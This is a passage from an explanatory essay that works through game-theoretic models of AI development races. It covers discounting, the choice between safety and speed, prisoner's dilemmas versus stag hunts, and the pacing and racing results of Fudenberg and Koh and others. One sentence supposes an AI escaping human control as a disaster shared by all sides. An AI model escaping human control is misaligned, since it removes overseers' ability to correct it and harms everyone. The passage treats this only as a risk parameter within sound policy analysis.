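If the two rivals in the showdown example somehow disarmed, each would get 5 a period. One of them could then arm in secret, again at a cost of 2, and be certain to win a showdown against its unarmed rival. It would get 2 − 2 = 0 this period and 10 in every later one, which is better than 5 a period if 10δ > 5, or δ > 1/2. Disarmament therefore survives only if the discount factor is at most one half, whereas the grim-trigger condition required it to be at least one half.

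Now suppose that in each period of the winner's dominance, the loser has some chance of regaining its strength, which would return both sides to an armed rivalry. The next table shows when a side gains by fighting or cheating.

| Chance each period that the loser recovers | When a showdown is better than armed peace | When secret arming is better than mutual disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discount factor above 0.67 | Discount factor above 0.5 |
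| 25% | Discount factor above 0.8 | Discount factor between 0.63 and 0.88 |
| 50% | Never | Never |

If the lead is permanent, patience makes peace harder to sustain. With a 50% chance of recovery, the lead lasts two periods on average, and the losses from a showdown exceed anything it could save. In the middle row, impatient rivals stay disarmed because they care too little about a future lead to make sacrifices for it now. Moderately patient rivals cheat because the lead lasts long enough to be worth having. Very patient rivals stay disarmed because they also care about the long armed rivalry that would follow the lead. So making rivals a little more patient could start a race, and making them more patient still could end it.

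Skaperdas doubts that rivals who distrust each other could keep up the complicated strategies the folk theorem relies on. Fearon makes a related point about civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can permanently cripple its opponents, leaving them unable to retaliate. However, McBride and Skaperdas accept that people who value the future highly also have more reason to build courts and other institutions that can enforce an agreement. Patient rivals are more willing to spend the time and money this takes, provided neither wins outright first.

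### Would a lead in AI last?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument that AGI could give its owner a permanent lead, before arguing against it. Advocates of racing believe that AGI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They argue that it could automate most work, including research, and that the resulting economic and technological lead would become a military one. If AI systems also speed up AI research, each advance brings the next one sooner, so a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it.

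Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the advocates' view with a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone yields 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. The table leaves out time, but whether patience can sustain restraint depends on how long the payoff of 4 lasts. If it lasts one year and both sides race afterwards, a discount factor of one half is enough to sustain restraint. If it lasts forever, as with a lasting lead in arms, no amount of patience is enough. Neither case includes the chance that the race ends in disaster for the winner too.

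Some people doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. If it could not, the other countries could hold out, at least by acting together, and might eventually catch up. Losing would then be much less frightening, and the race would have no obvious finishing line. There are good reasons to expect some catching up, since rivals can copy published methods, hire away researchers or steal a finished model. A country with nuclear weapons could also still threaten a stronger opponent. But a winner that foresaw this could use its lead to keep the others down, for instance by sabotaging their data centres. Nobody has yet won such a race, so we cannot tell from the evidence how long the lead would last.

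The answer probably depends on the kind of lead AI developers are competing for. A company with the best chatbot on the market can expect a rival to match it before long. That contest resembles the bottom row of the table, so patience should make cooperation easier. A government that expects the first AGI to decide the balance of power permanently is in the top row, where patience makes it more eager to win.

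Rivals' beliefs about the lead can cause trouble even if they are wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of an AGI race. A country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack first, particularly if the rival cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI against it. The same problem arises in Tingley's experiment, and a country that cares more about its distant future has a stronger reason to strike.

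## What changes when the decisive technology is expected soon?

A patient government may expect the decisive technology in two years or in thirty. The grim-trigger condition doesn't include that date, because it leaves out the prize the winner gets when AGI arrives. As AGI gets closer, both sides can act differently even if they care about the future just as much. Two models make the date the main variable. One gives the race a fixed number of steps, and the other lets the technology arrive in any round.

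### A race with a set number of steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two teams must each complete *W* development steps. A safe team completes one step per round. An unsafe team skips precautions and moves *s* times as fast, so it needs *W*/*s* rounds. In each round, the teams share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed, and a safe team pays *c* for its precautions. The first team to finish wins a prize, and teams that finish together split it. A team that skips precautions throughout the race has a chance *r* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings, and a team that skips them half the time has half that chance.

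The main examples set *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Two safe teams then earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.

Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit for tat. The next table gives average earnings per round when the prize is 10,000 and the disaster risk is 60%.

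| | Short race (100 steps) | Long race (1,000,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally safe team facing another like it | 51 | 1.0 |
| Conditionally safe team facing an unsafe one | 2 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe team facing a conditionally safe one | 61 | 0.8 |
| Unsafe team facing another unsafe one | 31 | 0.8 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma, and reciprocity does almost nothing to solve it. In the first round the unsafe team gets half a step ahead. A reciprocating rival cuts corners from the second round on, which matches the unsafe team's speed but doesn't close the gap, so the rival loses the whole prize. Retaliation costs the unsafe team part of a market worth 4 a round, while the prize is worth 150 a round to the winner.

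In the long race the prize is worth less than 0.02 a round, so half a step's lead hardly matters. The unsafe team is soon in a market with another unsafe team, earning 2 a round with a 60% chance of losing everything, and would have done better to be safe. The teams in this model don't discount the future, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from the length of the race.

### Where the teams' interests part

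In a very short race only the prize counts. Two safe teams each get half of it, spread over W rounds. Two unsafe teams get the same half *s* times as fast, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − *r*. The teams are therefore better off if all of them are safe when *s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether a single team prefers safety is a different question, which Han and colleagues answer with risk dominance. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe compares the two courses. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, *s* times as fast, with probability 1 − *r*. Safety is the better bet when 1/2 > *s*(1 − *r*)(1 + 1/2), or

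*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

In a very long race, the prize no longer affects the comparisons, which use the market earnings instead. The thresholds below use the numbers above and assume no inspections.

| Disaster risk above which | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| the teams earn more if all are safe | 33% | 50% |
| conditional safety is a better bet than being unsafe | 78% | 25% |
| unconditional safety is a better bet than being unsafe | 78% | 64% |

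In a short race with a risk of disaster between 33% and 78%, all the teams would gain from being safe, but each is tempted to cut corners, so Han and colleagues think regulators should step in. In a long race with a risk between 25% and 50%, reciprocity keeps the teams safe even though they would earn more if they all took the risk, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. The model defines "social welfare" as the average payoff of the racing teams and leaves out everyone else a disaster might harm, so this recommendation should not be read as advice for the public.

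The 25% figure also depends on the payoff formula's assumption that a conditionally safe team runs no disaster risk in the rounds when it copies an unsafe rival. That risk should grow with every unsafe round. If the formula included it, the team would earn 0.8 instead of 2.0 against an unsafe rival in the long race, its threshold would rise to 50%, and the zone of excessive caution would disappear. Long races would still be safer than short ones, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

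Inspections also work much better in long races. Suppose inspectors catch an unsafe team in half of all rounds, and the team loses its market earnings for those rounds. In a long race, always playing safe is then the better choice at any level of disaster risk. In a short race, the same inspections don't change either threshold, because the unsafe team still wins the prize. More competitors make a short race worse. With five teams instead of two, the disaster risk has to exceed 94% before safety is the better choice for each team.

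### How soon is soon?

The model measures time in steps rather than years. A race is short if the prize, divided by the number of steps, is much larger than the market earnings from one round. With a 60% risk and a prize of 10,000, an unsafe team gains by exploiting a conditionally safe one only if the race is shorter than about 5,000 steps. With a prize of 100,000, the threshold rises to 50,000 steps. The same expected date can therefore mean a short race for a lab that expects to dominate the world economy and a long one for a lab that cares mostly about this year's customers.

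The simulated teams also don't plan ahead. Each of the 100 teams occasionally compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy whichever strategy earns more. A team that could plan would see a reason to cut corners at the end of a long race. Suppose two conditionally safe teams are about to take the last of their million steps. If one cuts corners once, it finishes first and wins 10,000 instead of 5,000. This adds 0.6 in a million to its risk of losing earnings of about a million, an expected loss of 0.6, and its rival has no time to retaliate. A rival that foresaw this would cut corners a step earlier, and cooperation would unravel by backward induction.

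A long race also becomes a short one as the finish approaches, so teams that look ahead could develop the technology safely for years and then put speed ahead of safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, keeps them from knowing which round will be the last by running at least five rounds and then giving the race a 20% chance of ending after each one.

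### A race that could end in any round

The players in the RAND model are two countries that do plan ahead. Abraham and colleagues first have each country choose once between a baseline and an accelerated pace of AGI development. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

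Suppose A = 10, B = 2, *x* = 1/4 and *c* = 1. If both countries keep the baseline pace, each expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 7.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 7 and its rival expects 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 3. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − 1 = 5.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

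This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the expected gain is 2 and the cost is 1. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (1/2 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*. If the cost were 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

In each round of the repeated version, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*. If it doesn't, both countries collect an interim payoff from ordinary AI progress and choose again. When it does, they receive the payoffs in the table and the game ends. On average, AGI takes 1/(1 − *p*) rounds to arrive, and the countries collect *n* = *p*/(1 − *p*) interim payoffs first. If *p* is 0.8, they wait an average of five rounds and collect an average of four interim payoffs.

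Suppose each country gets an interim payoff of 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose first that each country must pick one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6 + *n* by holding back and 7 + 1.5*n* by accelerating. Accelerating is better at every value of *p*, so cooperation is not stable however distant AGI is expected to be. With these final payoffs, cooperation could be stable only if a country that accelerated alone earned less in the interim than one that held back, perhaps because customers avoided its rushed products. If it earned 0.8 a round, cooperation would be stable once AGI was more than six rounds away on average.

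Now let the countries react to each other with grim trigger. Holding back is still worth 6 + *n*. A country that betrays its rival gets 7 if AGI arrives that very round. Otherwise it collects 1.5 once, and both countries accelerate from then on, which is worth 5 + 0.5*n*. Cooperation is better if

6 + *n* > 7(1 − *p*) + *p*(1.5 + 5 + 0.5*n*).

Substituting *n* = *p*/(1 − *p*) and multiplying by 1 − *p* reduces this to *p*² − 2.5*p* + 1 < 0, or (*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 2) < 0. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, cooperation requires *p* > 0.5.

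| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Average wait in rounds | Value of holding back | Value of betrayal, then mutual acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 10.6 |

The countries can cooperate if they expect AGI to take more than two rounds on average. Two rounds are two years if they review their policies once a year, and six months if they can react every three months.

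### When a near date favours restraint

In this example, cooperation is possible when the technology is far off but not when it is expected soon, as is commonly believed. But modest changes to the payoffs reverse this result or remove it.

Suppose the cost of acceleration is 3 instead of 1, and each country must again keep to one pace. Against a rival that holds back, accelerating is now worth 5 + 1.5*n* and holding back is worth 6 + *n*. Holding back is better only if *n* is below 2, meaning AGI is less than three rounds away on average. Countries that fear AGI therefore have a strong reason to hold back when it is close. When it is far off, the extra interim profits from speed add up over many rounds and outweigh a danger that comes only at the end. Abraham and colleagues list a distant date among the things that make cooperation easier, but their condition gives that result only when the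 first-mover advantage outweighs the danger. With grim trigger, the more fearful countries can cooperate however far away AGI is.

The interim payoffs matter just as much. If two accelerating countries earned 1.2 a round instead of 0.5, with the cost back at 1, grim trigger would fail at every value of *p*. Too little time would remain to punish a betrayal if AGI were close, and the punishment, mutual acceleration, would have a higher payoff than the agreement if AGI were far off. It is hard to tell which interim payoff better describes AI. Racing developers spend enormous sums on computing, which makes mutual restraint look profitable, but each new model also brings in revenue.

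Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China, starting from a one-shot game whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play makes the competition worse, as does adding preemptive strikes or the sudden arrival of "wonder weapons". In this model, only cumulative dangers, such as misuse or the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

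### Racing changes the date

Abraham and colleagues keep *p* the same whatever the countries do, though they acknowledge that it might change as knowledge accumulates. It should also depend on the countries' choices, since countries accelerate to reach the technology sooner.

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 when both countries hold back, 0.7 in a round when one accelerates, and 0.6 when both do. Holding back is still worth 10, but the value of betrayal falls from 8.2 to 7.2, because a race shortens the period in which both countries collect interim payoffs and countries in this model gain nothing from having AGI sooner. In the steps model, by contrast, a team that finishes faster earns more per round. A government that badly wanted new medicines, or feared losing office before the prize came, would be closer to the steps model.

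*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an arrival date that depends on what firms do. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and spending on safety delays arrival. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. A short timeline can therefore result from racing as well as cause it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, adds that a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

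Expectations are partly self-fulfilling when racing brings AGI sooner. Suppose *p*, the chance that a round ends without AGI, is 0.6 when both countries hold back and 0.4 when both race. Two countries that trust each other can hold back and wait two and a half rounds on average for AGI. Two that expect each other to race will race, and get it in about 1.7. An observer who saw a short timeline and a race might conclude that the timeline had caused the race, when distrust had caused both.

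Haste can also delay the technology. Han and colleagues point out that a race might take longer if repeated unsafe behaviour is discovered or the public loses trust. The Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 deaths slowed the race to the Moon. If teams expected such delays, they would be less tempted to cut corners, even in a short race.

Once a race is well under way, the choice may be about when to deploy the technology rather than how fast to develop it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this choice for AGI and contrasts it with the one in the RAND model, which countries make before a race begins. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, its size cancels out when a country compares deploying with being beaten to it, and the fear of coming second determines the choice. This assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If one side's restraint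 could lead the other to hold back, the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan also warns that checking each other's research can slow a race during development but make its last stage, the "breakout", less stable.

### Whose expectations count?

Both countries in the RAND model hold the same beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Real governments may not, since they take advice from different experts, and experts disagree widely about the date.

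Suppose Country 1 thinks *p* is 0.3 and Country 2 thinks it is 0.8, with the payoffs in the original example. Against a rival playing grim trigger, Country 1 values holding back at 6.4 and betrayal at 6.9, so it accelerates. If Country 2 assumes its rival shares its view, it will hold back and be exploited. If Country 2 knows what its rival believes, it will expect the betrayal and accelerate too, even though it thinks AGI is five rounds away.

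Both countries can accelerate even if neither expects AGI soon. This happens if both think *p* is 0.8 but each believes the other thinks it is 0.3. Each then expects a payoff of 7 when it could have had 10. To avoid this, each would need to learn what the other believes. Better forecasts would not help, because their forecasts already agree.

States' confidence that the technology can be built also affects whether they race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, or to pause. States that are confident it can be built tend to race. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. The model has a single round, so its uncertainty is about whether racing would succeed,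 not when.

Private knowledge of an end date can sometimes preserve cooperation that public knowledge would destroy. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) considers two business partners who each choose in every round whether to work. Working costs the worker less than it benefits the other partner, say 1 compared with 3. The firm will close on a certain date, which each partner may or may not know.

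A partner who knows that the next round is the last still has a reason to work in this one, because an uninformed partner will work in the last round in return. Working lowers a partner's payoff by 1 now and raises the expected payoff in the last round by 3 times the chance that the other partner is uninformed. It is therefore worthwhile if each partner had at most a two-thirds chance of learning the date. Above that, informed partners must start shirking at random some rounds before the end. Each round in which a partner keeps working then makes it more likely that the partner does not know the date. Salmi proves that cooperation can last until near the end for any probability below 1 that both partners know the date, provided the firm is likely to survive long enough. If the date were common knowledge, both would shirk from the first round.

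But the last round of an AGI race awards the prize, unlike the last round of this partnership, which is worth no more than any other. A government that secretly learned the date could therefore gain much more by sprinting before its rival found out. Publishing the forecast would remove the surprise but give each government a reason to expect the other to sprint.

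## How does patience matter when the race could end in disaster for everyone?

An AI that escaped human control could harm the country that won the race as badly as the one that lost. A patient government gives more weight to such a disaster because it cares about the distant future the disaster would destroy, but it also gives more weight to a lasting lead. Which effect is stronger depends on when the danger comes and whether it ends once everyone stops. A shared danger also changes how each side should respond to a rival's restraint, even before we consider patience.

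### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher works through a simple case in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control of its AI, that side gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the side that builds it first loses control, both suffer the disaster.

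Suppose the disaster costs each side 9 and the winner has a 20% chance of losing control. A side that builds alone expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and its rival expects −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, and each side expects −1.8.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
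| **Lab A builds** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

The game is now a stag hunt, because a lab that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If the risk of losing control were 5%, building alone would be worth 0.5 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

If the disaster is *K* times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *K*). This threshold is 50% if the disaster is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thinks building AGI and using it are the same act, so a side that held back could not retaliate. The post argues that Ash's figure is right only for someone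 who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

The post also shows that the fear of losing never turns this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A greater fear of losing does, however, raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. With the payoffs in the table, Lab A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to do the same. If the loss from being beaten by the rival were 3 instead of 1, that threshold would be 62%. A larger risk of disaster lowers the threshold. At a 30% risk, with the loss back at 1, it is 26%.

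Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so". A player in a prisoner's dilemma who answered honestly would say no. Hassabis's answer is some evidence that he sees the race as a stag hunt, though he gave up nothing by saying it.

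Whether the risk is high enough depends on what a leader hopes to gain. A reader of the post objected that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers do not think about this, but the heads of AI labs might. If they do, an old or sick leader could have an unusually strong reason to hurry.

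*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a similar test for an international agreement. If the chance of doom is at least 10% and winning is worth at most 1.5, the agreement is stable as long as each side thinks it has less than a 74% chance of winning by breaking it. That figure follows if cooperation is worth 1 and both losing and doom are worth 0, since the expected value of breaking the agreement is then 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as cooperating.

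These calculations treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one state start ahead and give racing a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be terrible enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear it less, both race. Some cases in between are stag hunts, but in others the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader gives up little by pausing because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to overtake.

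### The fear of coming second

Tan is much more pessimistic about a race already under way. Suppose a working AGI is worth 6 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 1, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. A side that deploys first expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, while a side that lets its rival deploy first expects −5. Each side therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither did.

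Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 2, above which deploying is better than being beaten to it, to 12, above which deploying is worthwhile in its own right. If the harm from the disaster were 100 instead of 10, the region would run from 2 to 102. The lower limit doesn't change because the harm is the same whether a player deploys or is beaten to it. Tan adds that this holds however patient the players are.

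However, Tan compares −3 with −5 and leaves out the 0 that both sides would get if neither deployed. With that option included, this is another stag hunt. A side should wait if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will wait too. If the disaster means a loss of 100, a 4% chance is enough. So a worse disaster greatly reduces the trust needed for restraint. Tan argues that in a race already under way, a rival's acceleration is the default. That may be so, but then distrust causes the result, and anything that makes a rival's restraint believable would weaken it.

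Fear of disaster can even speed up a race if each side thinks its own AI is the safer one. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 10, and a side gives itself a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival only 40%. Its expected loss is 5 if it deploys first and 6 if the rival does, so it would deploy even for a worthless prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who worry most about AI may be the most eager to build it first.

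Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. With the original figures, guaranteeing the loser 45% of it would raise the lower limit from 2 to 22, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two sides together. The other remedy is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a deposit. To be fully effective, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much if the disaster were global.

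### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adds time, and therefore patience, to the analysis. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in the institutions that handle AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

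There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens if it has not already, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

Until then, each unit of capability a firm adds raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit its rival adds lowers it at a proportional rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Each firm sees the other's capability immediately.

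Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait. Firms in both profiles respond only to current positions, so unlike players of grim trigger, they do not punish past conduct.

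Suppose the two firms are level and on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β), which is slower by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but the firms avoid the danger. Fudenberg and Koh measure that danger by the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate at which racing forever would be worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms do better when both race than when both pace. They then cannot sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

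A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's capability keeps rising at full speed. If the effective hazard is above this second cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

### What patience adds

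With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard rises by 6.4124 for each unit of capability above the threshold. Racing firms' capability rises above the threshold by half a unit per unit of time, so the hazard after time *t* is about 3.2*t*.

A constant profit of 1 is worth 1/*r* at a discount rate of *r*, and growth lowers the rate that counts. Pacing together is therefore worth 1/(*r* − 0.5) for each unit of current profit. Racing together is worth

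R = ∫ exp(−(*r* − 1)*t* − 1.603*t*²) d*t*, taken from 0 to infinity,

where the squared term is the accumulated danger. The effective hazard is 1/R − (*r* − 1).

| Discount rate | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1053 | 0.1072 | 0.33 | Racing only |
| 3 | 0.4000 | 0.3448 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 1.0000 | 0.5677 | 1.26 | Pacing only |

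The boundaries between these outcomes are at discount rates of about 6.5 and 2.5. Each rate applies to the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, so if that took twenty years, a rate of 3 would be 15% a year. The rate must also be above α − β, which is 1 here, because otherwise racing without a disaster would have infinite value.

Patience matters because the gains from racing come early and the losses come late. A firm's profit at each date, multiplied by the chance that no disaster has yet happened, is higher under racing than under pacing until about 0.31 units of time have passed, and lower after that. At a discount rate of 10, a profit due at that point is worth only 4% of its face value today, so the firm gives little weight to the losses that follow. At a rate of 1.5, it is worth 63%, and the later losses outweigh the early gains.

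Suppose instead that the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − 1 + 0.9) and pacing 1/(*r* − 0.5), so pacing is better at every discount rate. Profits multiplied by the chance of survival grow at 0.1 under racing and 0.5 under pacing, so pacing is ahead at every date and a firm prefers it however it weighs one date against another. The effective hazard is 0.9, and both profiles are equilibria whatever the firms' patience. This is why Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows as the race goes on.

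A rival immediately sees when a firm speeds up and can match it, so cheating gains no head start. Patience therefore does not work here through the threat of punishment, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If firms can hide their progress, however, they are again tempted to cheat.

Patience can make one firm slow down without any promise from the other. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead of a rival that will always race. At a discount rate of 3, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing immediately and 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races immediately. At a rate of 1.5, it gets 0.568 from racing immediately and 0.593 from the delay, so it waits. Two very impatient firms cannot cooperate even by threatening to punish each other. Fudenberg and Koh prove that for firms that start level on the threshold, racing is the only possible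 outcome at low risk if the discount rate plus the effective hazard is above (α² + β²)/(α − β). That bound is 5 here, and a discount rate of 10 gives a sum of 10.33.

The firms' starting point also matters. At a discount rate of 3, evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than about 0.65 units above it. At 0.65 units, safety would take 1.3 units of time to catch up, and the firms would have about a 7% chance of surviving the wait because the capability they have already built stays dangerous during a pause. Firms that have gone that far prefer to keep racing and earn profits while they can.

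Faster safety research helps because racers then give up less by slowing down. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, the effective hazard at a rate of 3 would be 0.26, and pacing would be the only equilibrium left. But if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how fast safety advances.

### When stopping ends the danger

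In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the condition for stopping does not depend on the discount rate. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose that continuing for another week would permanently raise a firm's profits by 0.8%, with its rival's technology held fixed, but carries a 0.5% chance of disaster. If the firm's future is worth 100, the gain is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.5. If the firm is more patient and its future is worth 1,000, the gain is 8 and the expected loss is about 5. The firm continues in both cases because the gain and the loss are both proportional to the value of its future. It should stop when the percentage gain falls below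 the chance of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh use this condition to limit how far the race can go. It cannot end before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started, or continue past the point at which a firm would stop if it always imagined that its equally advanced rival was about to freeze. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 as the technology advances. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.3 from the technology itself, and two equally advanced firms can each gain another 0.5 by taking market share. The upper limit is where the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time, and the lower limit is about 1.9. If market shares were fixed, both firms would stop at about 1. Patience changes none of these figures, though it may affect where between the limits the race ends.

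The two papers differ because they describe different dangers, which Gan (2026) calls state hazard and step hazard in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. State hazard comes from keeping a capable model in use, so it adds up over time. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model that may behave in unforeseen ways, so it adds up with each advance. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* all the danger is state hazard, so racing today creates risks that firms will face for as long as they stay above the threshold. In *Racing to Ruin* each advance carries its own danger, which ends once the firm has taken the step. Gan assumes that the two kinds are equally important for AI, but nobody has measured either.

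### How much could patience change?

Gan's estimates suggest that impatience explains little of the speed of the AI race. In his model, three labs develop AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the labs race, and would take 69 months under a rule that made all three devote the same, jointly chosen share of their computing power to research.

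Gan assumes that labs discount the future by 0.25% a month. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples its reluctance to wait. Together, these would lead a lab to refuse a month's delay only if it cut the total hazard by less than 0.0075. At racing speed, a further month of delay would cut the hazard by 0.083. Discounting would have to be about eleven times as heavy to explain the race, so Gan attributes the rest to competition for the prize.

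However, that share for competition is what remains after everything else is accounted for. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario. If that chance is 25% instead, the share of the extra risk that he attributes to competition falls from 65% to 44%. He also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, so a patient lab has good reason to reach that point but little reason to hurry, because it loses almost nothing with each month of delay.

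All these results depend on the number of developers. In Gan's model, each lab becomes more reluctant to slow down as more labs join. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers model only two firms. A third developer that never paused would weaken the case for pacing between the other two, since their restraint would no longer remove the danger.

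A danger that firms cannot influence can also make patient firms behave like impatient ones. If two firms have a discount rate of 3 and face an additional constant hazard of 4, they will act as if their discount rate were 7, and in the worked example racing is then the only outcome left. People may respond to danger in the same way. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that as existential risk rises, individuals become more impatient and invest less in reducing that risk.

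In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms also know exactly how dangerous the technology is. In the worked example with a discount rate of 3, racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard rises by less than about 2.9 for each unit above the threshold, and pacing is the only equilibrium if it rises by more than about 7.5. Real developers disagree about the risk by much more than that. Two equally patient firms could therefore disagree about whether to race, and one that thought the danger was small would race even if it cared a lot about the distant future.

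In these two papers, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits, even if it kills millions of people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted any of the harm to others. A government might count much more of that harm, at least to its own citizens, so its patience could matter more than a company's.

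## Why does the time needed to notice and answer cheating matter?

The grim-trigger test assumes that each lab sees what its rival did last year and responds this year. A lab that could race in secret for several years would collect the temptation payoff in each of those years. Cheating is therefore more attractive the longer the rival takes to notice and respond, even if both sides are patient.

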